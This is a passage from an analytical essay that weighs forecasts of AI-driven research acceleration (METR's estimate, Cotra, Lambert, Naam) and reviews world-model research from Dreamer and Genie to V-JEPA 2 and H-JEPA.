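| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no ceiling |

The pace of progress rises even less than *R* if researchers duplicate work. At λ = 0.6, a 5.7-fold rise in *R* makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Near the ceiling, extra AI researchers no longer offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With β = 0.5, each doubling of software then takes 1.4 times as long as the last, even if *r* was well above 1. With a negative ρ, progress therefore speeds up at first and then slows down, when it would otherwise have kept accelerating.

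How long the burst lasts depends on ρ. Epoch AI cites a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of −0.4, and argues that at that value a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought says estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, but thinks the value for AI research is between −0.2 and 0.

Its best reason is that better software lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, while a factory has no real equivalent. The economic studies mostly compare workplaces where the ratio of labour to equipment differs by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Finally, businesses often find ways round a shortage if they have time to reorganize, and AI researchers might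 reorganize in days.

These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but most of them don't support any particular replacement. Forethought bases its lower limit of −0.2 partly on a judgement that unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely speed up progress more than 30-fold, but a sceptic could reject that judgement. It concludes, fairly cautiously, that there is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

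The weight on computing power, *a*, also matters, though it gets less attention. At ρ = −0.4, raising *a* from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 20 to 2.4. A laboratory whose researchers are already waiting for chips therefore has less to gain from automation than one with chips to spare.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how easily AI laboratories can substitute between computing power and researchers, using 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If laboratories responded by buying much more of it per employee, the two must be fairly easy to substitute. Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when staff become 1 per cent more expensive relative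 to compute.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which puts ρ at about 0.6 and removes the ceiling. But larger models may need larger experiments. When the researchers measured computing power by the number of near-full-size experiments it could run, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

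Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no actual data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Forethought also objects to the second estimate because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. Fewer near-full-size experiments have therefore been possible over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

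A newer test is METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it counts against the most extreme view, that more research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster. It does not test the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. This is because, in the table, ten times the labour gives an *R* between 2.4 and 3.2 for every value of ρ from −0.4 to 0, a difference that would be very hard to detect from outside. With a thousand times the labour, the highest *R* is more than six times the lowest.

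The formula also assumes that a laboratory can put any number of researchers to work at once. Trammell (2026) doubts this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some tests have to wait for the results of others. AI research has similar sequences, and a million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Better coordination tools raise the limit, so the outcome depends on how fast they improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual model holds. If they improve more slowly but still outpace the rest of the technology, an explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has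 studied which of these applies.

Some algorithms might also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found that algorithmic progress was faster at the largest scales. In the extreme case, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would soon stop benefiting from better algorithms, however many its AI discovered. But laboratories may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they were planning such runs, and an AI with a fixed supply of chips might look for different methods.

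In practice the supply of chips won't stay fixed. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power and so raise the ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop. It could still keep progress going after a burst of software improvement has reached its ceiling.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra's case for a very fast outcome starts with METR's estimate. She reasons that if overall progress has doubled, AI must have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and that better models should make them even more productive. If this compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

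A simple calculation shows how compounding could give such a short time. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years' worth of ordinary progress in the 12 months to October. If every such block of progress doubled the pace, the next would take six months, the one after three months, then six weeks, and the whole remaining series would take 12 months. If each block raised the pace by only 20 per cent, the series would take five years.

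So the extrapolation depends on the pace continuing to rise as steeply as it just has, which the growth model gives reason to doubt. At *r* = 1.2, software has to improve about a thousandfold before its growth rate doubles, so an acceleration as large as the recent one must have come mostly from another source. The most likely source is the handover of work from people to AI. That can raise research effort much faster than software improves, but it ends once AI does all the work.

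Cotra allows for part of this problem. Easy ideas run out sooner at the new pace, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain that pace. Her argument depends on the contribution rising faster than that.

There is some evidence that self-improvement has been accelerating. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that each additional ECI point must recently have been adding more to research productivity than the one before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, they attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3.

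METR also reported seeing no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, which weakens this evidence. A bottleneck that appears only when AI labour has grown a thousandfold would also not be visible yet.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, lists three things that runaway improvement requires:

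1. The loop is closed, so models can go on producing better models.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so each model brings a bigger improvement than the last.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

He expects friction to undermine all three. One source is that the range of research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but a lower loss does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which means watching many numbers at once. In the later stages of training, Lambert says, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also expects more repetition and waste as laboratories add agents.

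Cunningham and colleagues show how an acceleration can end if AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose two parts of training each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that part to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other part too.

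However, Lambert's third requirement is stricter than necessary. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers wastes much of their effort, yet progress still accelerates if β is 0.5. Friction stops the acceleration only if it brings *r*, the strength of the whole loop, below the threshold. Lambert's historical evidence is also weak. He quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder and cited the fall in patents per thousand people since 1900. The number of patents is a poor measure of how much each invention is worth, and those inventors did not have tools that became better at inventing.

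Whether a straight-line forecast implies steady or accelerating progress depends on the scale. Forethought notes that chess programs' ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. Those ratings are logarithmic, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues likewise treat ECI as the logarithm of capability, so a straight line on that index could still mean very rapid change.

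Someone on Cotra's side can reply that the pace of progress METR measured already includes the slowdown from duplication and waste. Lambert wrote in March, before that evidence existed. But METR's benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, where he already expected AI to do well. He disputes that getting better at such tasks makes a model equally better at building its successor, and benchmark scores can't settle that.

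Cunningham and colleagues point out that the self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Those could accelerate while abilities that are harder to check, or that require scarce data, improve at their usual rate. A laboratory might then have a system that was superhuman at improving algorithms but still short of AGI. The gap could also close suddenly if the system discovered, say, a way to learn from far fewer examples.

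### Naam's weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, but he does not expect an intelligence explosion. He argues that impressive results hide sharply diminishing returns, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

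Cunningham and colleagues describe direct evidence of diminishing returns from METR, which had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People also compete at this task, and their contributions cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but nearly stopped finding more after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may keep finding improvements for longer. Still, this is what one would expect if AI quickly makes the easy improvements but not the harder ones.

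Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but he is much more pessimistic than they are. Their figure of 9 per cent per ECI point falls short of the required 15 per cent by a factor of less than two. Against the same threshold, a shortfall of five to ten times would mean that research effort had risen only about 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points, rather than fourfold. That smaller rise isn't unreasonable, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and such reports tend to be too high.

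Naam published his essay on 27 September, almost six weeks before METR's report, and argued in part that there were no signs of acceleration. Cotra can now dispute that with evidence. But an acceleration need not be self-sustaining. Suppose the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. A gain in software then produces a second gain half as large, which produces a third a quarter as large as the first, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If staff and chips kept growing as before, software progress would end up twice as fast as it would be without AI, and stay at that pace.

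The same calculation casts doubt on Naam's estimate. A loop with a fifth of the necessary strength would speed up software progress by only 25 per cent, and a loop with a tenth by about 11 per cent. If METR is right that the pace has doubled and that AI now causes most of the acceleration, the loop probably has at least half the necessary strength. Naam could reply that most of METR's team would not be surprised if the speed-up were only 1.3 times, and that hiring or a few good ideas may explain more of the change than METR thinks. He could also accept that the loop is stronger than he estimated and keep his conclusion, since half the necessary strength is still not enough.

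Cotra's argument depends on the loop continuing to strengthen past the threshold. Lambert doubts it will keep its strength as research gets more complicated, and Naam doubts it is anywhere near strong enough now. Davidson has moved towards Cotra's view without adopting it. He concludes from METR's report that better models add much more research labour than he had thought, and that research effort produces somewhat more progress than he had thought. He has changed his mind only slightly about how far labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and thinks the outcome "could still go either way".

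Better data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI, and how much each new model raises productivity. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see how many agents it takes before adding more stops helping. A laboratory could run that experiment now and repeat it with each new model to see whether that number changes.

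## How does a world model work, and what can today's do?

Whatever automation does to the pace of research, Hassabis and LeCun both expect AGI to need a world model. The idea is older than AI research. As an article on 虎嗅 recounts, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the human mind carries a small model of the outside world and of its own possible actions, so that people can try out alternatives in their heads first. Engineers now write the core of such a model as a function:

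*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the state of a situation, *a* is an action and *s*′ is the state that follows. A neural network learns *f* from recordings of actions and their results. (Whether language models learn something similar from text alone is a separate dispute.)

### From prediction to decision

A robot arm that plans with *f* repeats five steps:

1. It encodes the view from its camera. A network called an encoder turns the image into a latent state, a set of numbers that describes the scene.
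2. It predicts. Starting from that state, it applies *f* to one imagined action after another, using each predicted state as the start of the next step.
3. It scores each imagined future, usually by how far the final state is from the goal.
4. It carries out the first action of the best plan.
5. It takes a new image and starts again, so the next plan begins from what really happened.

Suppose the arm has to push a glass onto a coaster 30 cm away, on a table that ends at 45 cm. At each step, it can wait, push gently to move the glass 10 cm, or push hard to move it 20 cm. Its *f* adds the length of the push to the glass's position. With two steps, there are nine possible plans. Two hard pushes would leave the glass 10 cm too far, while a hard push followed by a gentle one would put it exactly on the coaster.

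So the arm pushes hard, but the table is wet and the glass slides to 26 cm instead of 20. If the arm stuck to its plan, it would push the glass past the coaster. Instead, it can take a new image and plan again. *f* then predicts that the glass will be at 26 cm if the arm waits, 36 cm after a gentle push and 46 cm after a hard one, which would send it over the edge. The arm therefore stops, leaving the glass 4 cm short of the coaster.

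The new image corrected the arm's estimate of the state, but *f* still predicts that a hard push will move the glass 20 cm. The arm will repeat its mistake unless something updates *f*, which is again the problem of continual learning.

Nine plans are easy to compare, but three possible actions at each of 50 steps give about 7 × 10²³ plans, so real planners test only some of them. A common method is to sample random sequences of actions, keep those with the best scores, draw new sequences similar to them, and repeat this a few times. Other planners start from a rough plan and adjust its actions little by little, much as training adjusts a network's parameters.

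A system can also use *f* before it has to act. It practises on the model's predictions to learn a policy, which maps each state directly to an action. Acting is then fast because it requires no search.

### Training in imagination

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the designer of the Gödel machine, gave this second approach its modern form in 2018. One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, a second predicted the next list, and a very small third network chose the actions. For a game about dodging fireballs, they trained the third network entirely inside a simulation generated by the second, and it then worked in the real game. Early versions failed because they learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing but had no effect on the monsters in the real game.

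The latent state in DeepMind's MuZero (2019) only had to predict what matters for choosing a move, namely the reward, the likely outcome and which moves looked promising, rather than reproduce the picture. MuZero combined these predictions with a search through possible moves, and mastered Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules.

The Dreamer programs play less structured games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, which was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. Every copy of Dreamer succeeded within 100 million steps of play, but a household robot can't practice for that many steps in a real kitchen.

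Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore set Dreamer 4 a harder task. It had to learn from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself until the test. The model first learned to predict the video, given the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, where reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat actions that did better than expected.

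Hafner and colleagues took precautions against the trick with the monsters. During training, they penalized the policy for straying too far from what it had learned by imitating people. The recordings also included extra examples of successful play, which they used to train the policy but not the predictor, because a predictor trained mostly on successes tends to predict that every attempt succeeds.

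In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time and an iron one 29 per cent of the time. A rival agent, which started from Google's Gemma 3 model and learned only by imitation, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in about seven games (0.7 per cent) and was the first agent to do so after learning only from recordings. Even in the games where it made the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds, it found them only about one time in 40.

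Dreamer 4's predictor did better than its policy. In a separate test of the predictor, a person played inside it and tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. It simulated the game accurately enough for the player to complete 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to add large buildings after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4 bases each frame on only the last 9.6 seconds, so anything that has been out of view for longer may have changed when the player turns back.

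The results on transfer may matter more for robots, because video is plentiful but very little of it comes with a record of the actions that produced it. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, Dreamer 4 predicted the effects of actions 85 or 100 per cent as well as with all of them, depending on the measure. When they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the figures were 76 and 80 per cent in the game's two other dimensions, which look completely different. Dreamer 4 had trained on video of those dimensions, though, and a version without that video did poorly. The model could apply what it had learned about the controls to a new place, but it still needed video of that place.

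### Worlds that people can explore

Dreamer 4 simulates one game. Google DeepMind's Genie models take a description or a picture and generate video of a world that a user can move around in. Models of this kind typically learn by removing random noise that developers have added to video, using the earlier frames and the user's controls.

Genie 3, from 2025, took up to a minute of earlier detail into account for each frame and stayed consistent for "multiple minutes", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*. Hafner and colleagues point out that users could only move the camera and press one general "interact" button, which is too little even for Minecraft.

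Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. It adds sound, and users can change the weather or introduce a character by typing while the world runs. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a Gemini language model monitors the frames, plans the next steps of an event and checks whether they happened. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that only selected testers had access at launch. Google has since opened it to some subscribers and to developers.

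Sources disagree about how long Genie 4's worlds stay consistent. gen-ai.news' *Google’s Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026) gives two minutes, twice its figure for Genie 3. *Genie 4*, the page from its developer, Google DeepMind, gives "around a minute of continuous interaction", which is the safer figure. It is hard to see any progress in duration since Genie 3, although the figures for the two models may not measure the same thing.

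Objects also change while a world is running. Popular AI collected examples that viewers had spotted in Google's own demonstrations, including a castle tower that turned from square to round within about ten seconds and a motorcyclist who acquired a helmet although the prompt had ruled one out. The tower couldn't change this way in an ordinary game engine, which stores its shape, but Genie generates the tower again in every frame.

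World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded in April 2024, takes a different approach to this problem. Its product Marble builds scenes as 3D geometry, which stays the same when nobody is looking at it. But geometry alone isn't enough to predict what will happen if somebody pushes the tower over.

Google hopes to train agents and robots in Genie's worlds, which requires physics that is accurate as well as convincing. Popular AI notes that Google's launch examples include no repeatable test comparing Genie 4's predictions with measured motion. In one early experiment, the Gemini 4 Argon model writes a plan for a robot and Genie 4 renders the robot carrying it out. The rendering is weak evidence that the plan would work, because a model trained to produce plausible video may show a success that a real robot could not repeat.

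Google's researchers are fairly modest about today's world models. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* (May 2026), they compare them with language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. They also say that companies use the term "world model" for such different things that direct comparison is hardly possible.

### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

A model that generates video of a field has to place every blade of grass. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) use this example in *V-JEPA 2* to argue that much of the effort is wasted, because such details are unpredictable and rarely matter. Their alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. It predicts the latent state of a scene without generating the image. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as learning which parts of the future are predictable and relevant.

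Meta released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025 after training it on more than a million hours of internet video. The model learned by using the visible patches of each clip to predict an encoder's description of the hidden ones. If the encoder gave every video the same description, the predictions would all be correct but useless, a failure called collapse. To prevent this, V-JEPA 2 takes the correct answers from a second copy of the encoder that changes slowly and is not trained directly.

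At this stage the model could predict missing parts of a video but not the effect of an action. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's position in every frame. This second network is *f* in the formula. The latent state for an image contains about 360,000 numbers, compared with about 197,000 in the image itself. The encoder simplifies a scene by making the useful information easier to extract, not necessarily by reducing the amount of data.

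To give the arm a task, a person shows it a photograph of the desired result. The planner then searches for movements whose predicted latent state is close to the photograph's. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm moved its gripper to within 4 cm of a target. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere. These figures are rough, because they are based on ten trials per task in each laboratory. Thirteen successes in 20 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 41 to 85 per cent.

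The arm also had help with the longer tasks, for which people in effect did the long-range planning. For picking and placing, they supplied two extra photographs, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and decided in advance how many steps the arm would take toward each.

### How errors compound

People had to divide up the task because predictions get worse the further ahead they go. Let *e* be the largest error that *f* makes in a single step, and let *L* be the factor by which each step enlarges any error that is already there. If the predicted state is off by *x* before a step, it is off by at most *Lx* + *e* afterwards. Starting from a perfect description, the error after *H* steps is therefore at most

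*e* + *Le* + *L*²*e* + … + *L*^(*H*−1)*e* = *e* × (*L*^*H* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

The table shows this limit for *e* = 0.01, which is one centimetre if the distances are in metres. (When *L* is exactly 1, the sum is simply *e* × *H*.)

| | After 5 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| *L* = 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| *L* = 1.1 | 0.06 | 11.6 |

*L* makes little difference over five steps, but over 50 it can mean an error of more than 11 metres instead of 10 centimetres. These are worst-case figures, and real errors partly cancel out. *L* depends on the world as well as on the model. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it started, so errors in predicting its position shrink. Errors can grow when a glass is at the edge of a table, because moving it a millimetre can make the difference between it staying there and falling.

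The number of steps a model can predict ahead grows more slowly than its accuracy. If a plan can tolerate an error of 10 centimetres, a model with *L* = 1.1 can predict seven steps ahead. Making each prediction ten times as accurate extends that to only 25 steps.

Taking a new image after each action resets the error, but the planner must still look far ahead to choose a first action that suits the whole task. Developers can make a model more robust by training it on slightly wrong inputs. V-JEPA 2's robot model is trained on its own predictions, and Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the frames it predicts from.

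Another remedy is to take fewer, longer steps. If each step covered ten of the old ones, five would be enough, and if each were as accurate as a short step, the limit would be 0.06 instead of 11.6. But if a long step is no better than ten short ones in a row, it adds an error of up to 0.16 and enlarges earlier errors 2.6 times, so the limit after five steps is still 11.6. A hierarchy of long and short steps therefore reduces the error only if the long steps stay accurate, which probably requires them to predict something simpler.

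### H-JEPA

People plan this way all the time. 凤凰网's *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026) gives the example of a trip from Beijing to Shanghai. A traveller first decides to take the train, then works out how to get to the station, and doesn't consider the height of the station steps while buying the ticket. LeCun proposed a hierarchical JEPA in 2022, and according to 凤凰网, a complete, reproducible version took four years to appear.

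By then LeCun had left Meta for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a startup that builds world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. The new model's paper lists AMI as an affiliation for all five authors.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks as many as four JEPAs. Each level has its own latent space, and each of its steps covers twice as much time as a step on the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal. The first state it predicts along that route becomes the goal for the next level down, and so on until the bottom level chooses the movements.

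All the levels train together, and the higher ones tend to drop whatever they can't predict over their longer steps. One test used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in a maze. The higher levels retained the ant's position but lost the position of its legs, which swing back and forth many times faster than the ant moves through the maze. These levels therefore predict something simpler, as the error formula requires.

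| Levels | Mazes solved with the full hierarchy | Mazes solved when only the bottom level plans, with the best higher-level score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | – |
| 2 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 73% | 22% |
| 4 | 63% | 27% |

The three-level model solved four times as many mazes as the single-level one, and its planner used less computing power. The four-level model did worse than the three-level one, but this could be chance, since Zhang and colleagues trained each model only three times.

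The right-hand column comes from an experiment in which the bottom level planned alone but measured its distance from the goal in a higher level's latent space. This helped a little, but with three levels, most of the improvement appeared only when the higher levels also set subgoals. A hierarchy that set subgoals but used the same latent space on every level solved little more than half as many mazes as H-JEPA.

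Subgoals limit compounding error, and they also give the planner a target it can approach more directly. In a maze, the right route often leads away from the goal at first, so a planner that always tries to get closer will get stuck. Zhang and colleagues scored how steadily the measured distance to a target fell along expert routes, with 1 meaning that it never rose. The scores were between 0.48 and 0.75 for the final goal, and between 0.89 and 1 for the next subgoal.

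The hierarchy did not help in every task. In Push-T, where the task is to push a T-shaped block, two levels did at least as well as one, but three did badly. The likely cause is a shortage of data. Longer steps require longer recordings, and most Push-T recordings are short, so the three-level model could use only 58 per cent of the training examples and the four-level model 14 per cent.

A second hierarchical model also showed a benefit, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to H-JEPA. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored too, describes a high-level model that generates states within easy reach and a low-level model that computes how to get there. The system did 135 per cent better than planning on a single level.

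Li, Zhou and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2026) found in *WARP-JEPA* that H-JEPA spent about 97 per cent of its running time on long tasks searching for a plan, and that an attempt could last a minute and a half on a fast chip. They also found that plans predicted to end closer to the goal did not always succeed more often. On Push-T, H-JEPA's usual search found plans with a predicted distance from the goal of 16.9, against 73.7 for a network that had learned to propose actions similar to those in the recordings. Yet the search succeeded in 42 per cent of attempts and the network in 48 per cent.

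This resembles the problem with Ha and Schmidhuber's monsters. A planner that searches hard enough will find plans that look good only because *f* is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore let the network suggest plans and used the world model mainly to choose among them. On long tasks this was 10 to 19 times as fast, and it raised success rates by up to 33 percentage points without changing the world model. Some failures that people attribute to world models may be failures of planning.

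*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a similar gain from training one model to predict both the next latent state and suitable actions. The model succeeded on 89.7 per cent of tasks with a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6 per cent for earlier JEPAs, and on 46.2 per cent of long tasks, compared with 10.9 per cent.

H-JEPA itself has not yet controlled a real robot. Zhang and colleagues tested it on recordings of real robots by comparing its planned path with an expert's. Adding a second level improved the match, but only after they changed the training. Without that change, the score was zero because the encoder had learned to represent the room, which was easy to predict, and leave out the arm.

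### What is still missing

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that "world model" has come to mean everything that current AI lacks. The results above support a more specific list of what is missing.

The most obvious weakness of today's world models is in handling long stretches of time. Genie 4 runs for about a minute, Dreamer 4 works from less than ten seconds of memory, and LeWAM still fails at more than half of its long tasks. Clearing up a kitchen takes half an hour, and a model would have to remember some objects that are out of sight in cupboards for most of that time.

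The outcome of touching an object is harder to predict than that of moving past it, because a small difference in where a finger lands determines whether the object slips. Hierarchy may help less here than in a maze. Zhang and colleagues found that higher levels drop detail only if some parts of a scene change much faster than others. In their manipulation tasks, everything changed at roughly similar speeds, so the higher levels had little to leave out. LeWAM's 89.7 per cent shows that the problem of contact can be overcome, at least in the tests Balestriero chose.

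People are also hard to model. Google DeepMind lists interactions between several independent agents among Genie 4's unsolved problems, and its researchers told heise online that understanding human behaviour in unpredictable situations would come only after the present challenges. A person who sees a robot coming may step aside, wait or move the glass out of its way, depending on what they think the robot is about to do. The latent state would have to include the person's intentions, which cameras don't record.

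The formula *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*) predicts only one future, but a glass at the edge of a table may have an even chance of falling. H-JEPA is trained to minimize squared error, and the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the two outcomes, a glass halfway to the floor. A generative model can instead sample one of the possible futures, but a planner then needs many samples to estimate how likely the glass is to fall.

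H-JEPA's higher levels deal with uncertainty partly by leaving out what they can't predict. In one test, a dot moved around four rooms and occasionally jumped to a random place, and the higher levels gradually lost track of it. This did no harm because the dot was irrelevant to the task. In a self-driving car, however, the higher levels could leave out a child playing beside the road, who is also hard to predict. The lowest level might still register the child in time to brake, but the levels that choose the route and speed would have planned without taking the child into account.

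## Do language models already contain world models?

Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2's robot model specifically to predict what a movement will do. A language model is first trained only to predict the next token, so whatever it learns about falling glasses comes from data about them, mostly text. If that is enough to give it a usable world model, the second bottleneck may already be partly overcome.

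### LeCun's argument and Brockman's reply

LeCun thinks it isn't enough. In his view, predicting tokens works for text, which consists of a limited set of symbols, but can't cope with the continuous, noisy, high-dimensional data that robots and self-driving cars depend on, such as video from a camera. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next image. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions". He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that seeing and moving around are easy for people but hard for machines. Dina reports that he told a Paris conference in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

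Brockman took the opposite view in spring 2026, some months before he announced the AGI era. He said it was settled that text models can understand how the world works.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests how he could be right: a model may learn cause and effect from text about actions, even though next-token training is not aimed at it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls knowledge acquired this way an implicit world model. An explicit world model learns from pairs of actions and outcomes, whereas the training objective of an implicit one does not include actions. The difference remains, but it is smaller than it used to be because reinforcement learning now trains language models on the results of their own actions, at least on a computer.

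LeCun and Brockman may also be talking about different abilities. A model could know that a glass will break if it falls but be unable to predict from video where the pieces will land.

### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approached the question mathematically. (Other papers often cite their work as *General agents need world models*.) They describe an environment by its transition probabilities, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. This is the function *f* from the previous section with chance added. They assume that:

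- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current one completely;
- the probabilities never change;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances;
- for every goal with up to *n* successive subgoals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

They prove that anyone who can watch this agent choose can work out an estimate *P̂* of each probability *P*, with an error of at most

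|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

In this method, a researcher offers the agent choices between two goals. Suppose that when a robot pushes a plastic cup in a certain way, the cup sometimes falls off the table. The robot must either press a blue button and then push the cup 100 times with at most 30 falls, or press a red button and then push it 100 times with more than 30 falls. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. The researcher repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 30. If the robot switches from red to blue at around 40, the chance of a fall is about 40 per cent. The researcher learns this without looking inside the robot or asking it to predict anything.

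The table gives the largest possible error, in percentage points, for an event that really happens half the time.

| | 11 subgoals | 101 subgoals | 1,001 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| δ = 0.5 | 32 | 10 | 3 |
| δ = 0.9 | 71 | 22 | 7 |

An error of 71 points means the agent's choices may reveal nothing about the odds, since an estimate of a 50 per cent chance can't be off by more than 50 points. But an agent that can pursue a thousand subgoals must have the odds nearly right, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large relative to the chance itself. With δ at 0.1 and 101 subgoals, the error for an event with a 0.1 per cent chance can be nearly five times that chance, so a fairly capable agent may know almost nothing about unusual accidents.

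Agents that optimize only for the next step are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect without containing any information about the probabilities. The theorem therefore applies to a language model that works through long tasks as an agent, but not to next-token prediction itself.

The theorem's assumptions are strict, and one of them fails in any environment where some changes can't be undone, such as a glass breaking. However, in an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't cover. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) has since extended the proof to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they see only in part. He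 also showed that the agent can master fewer goals than the original proof required.

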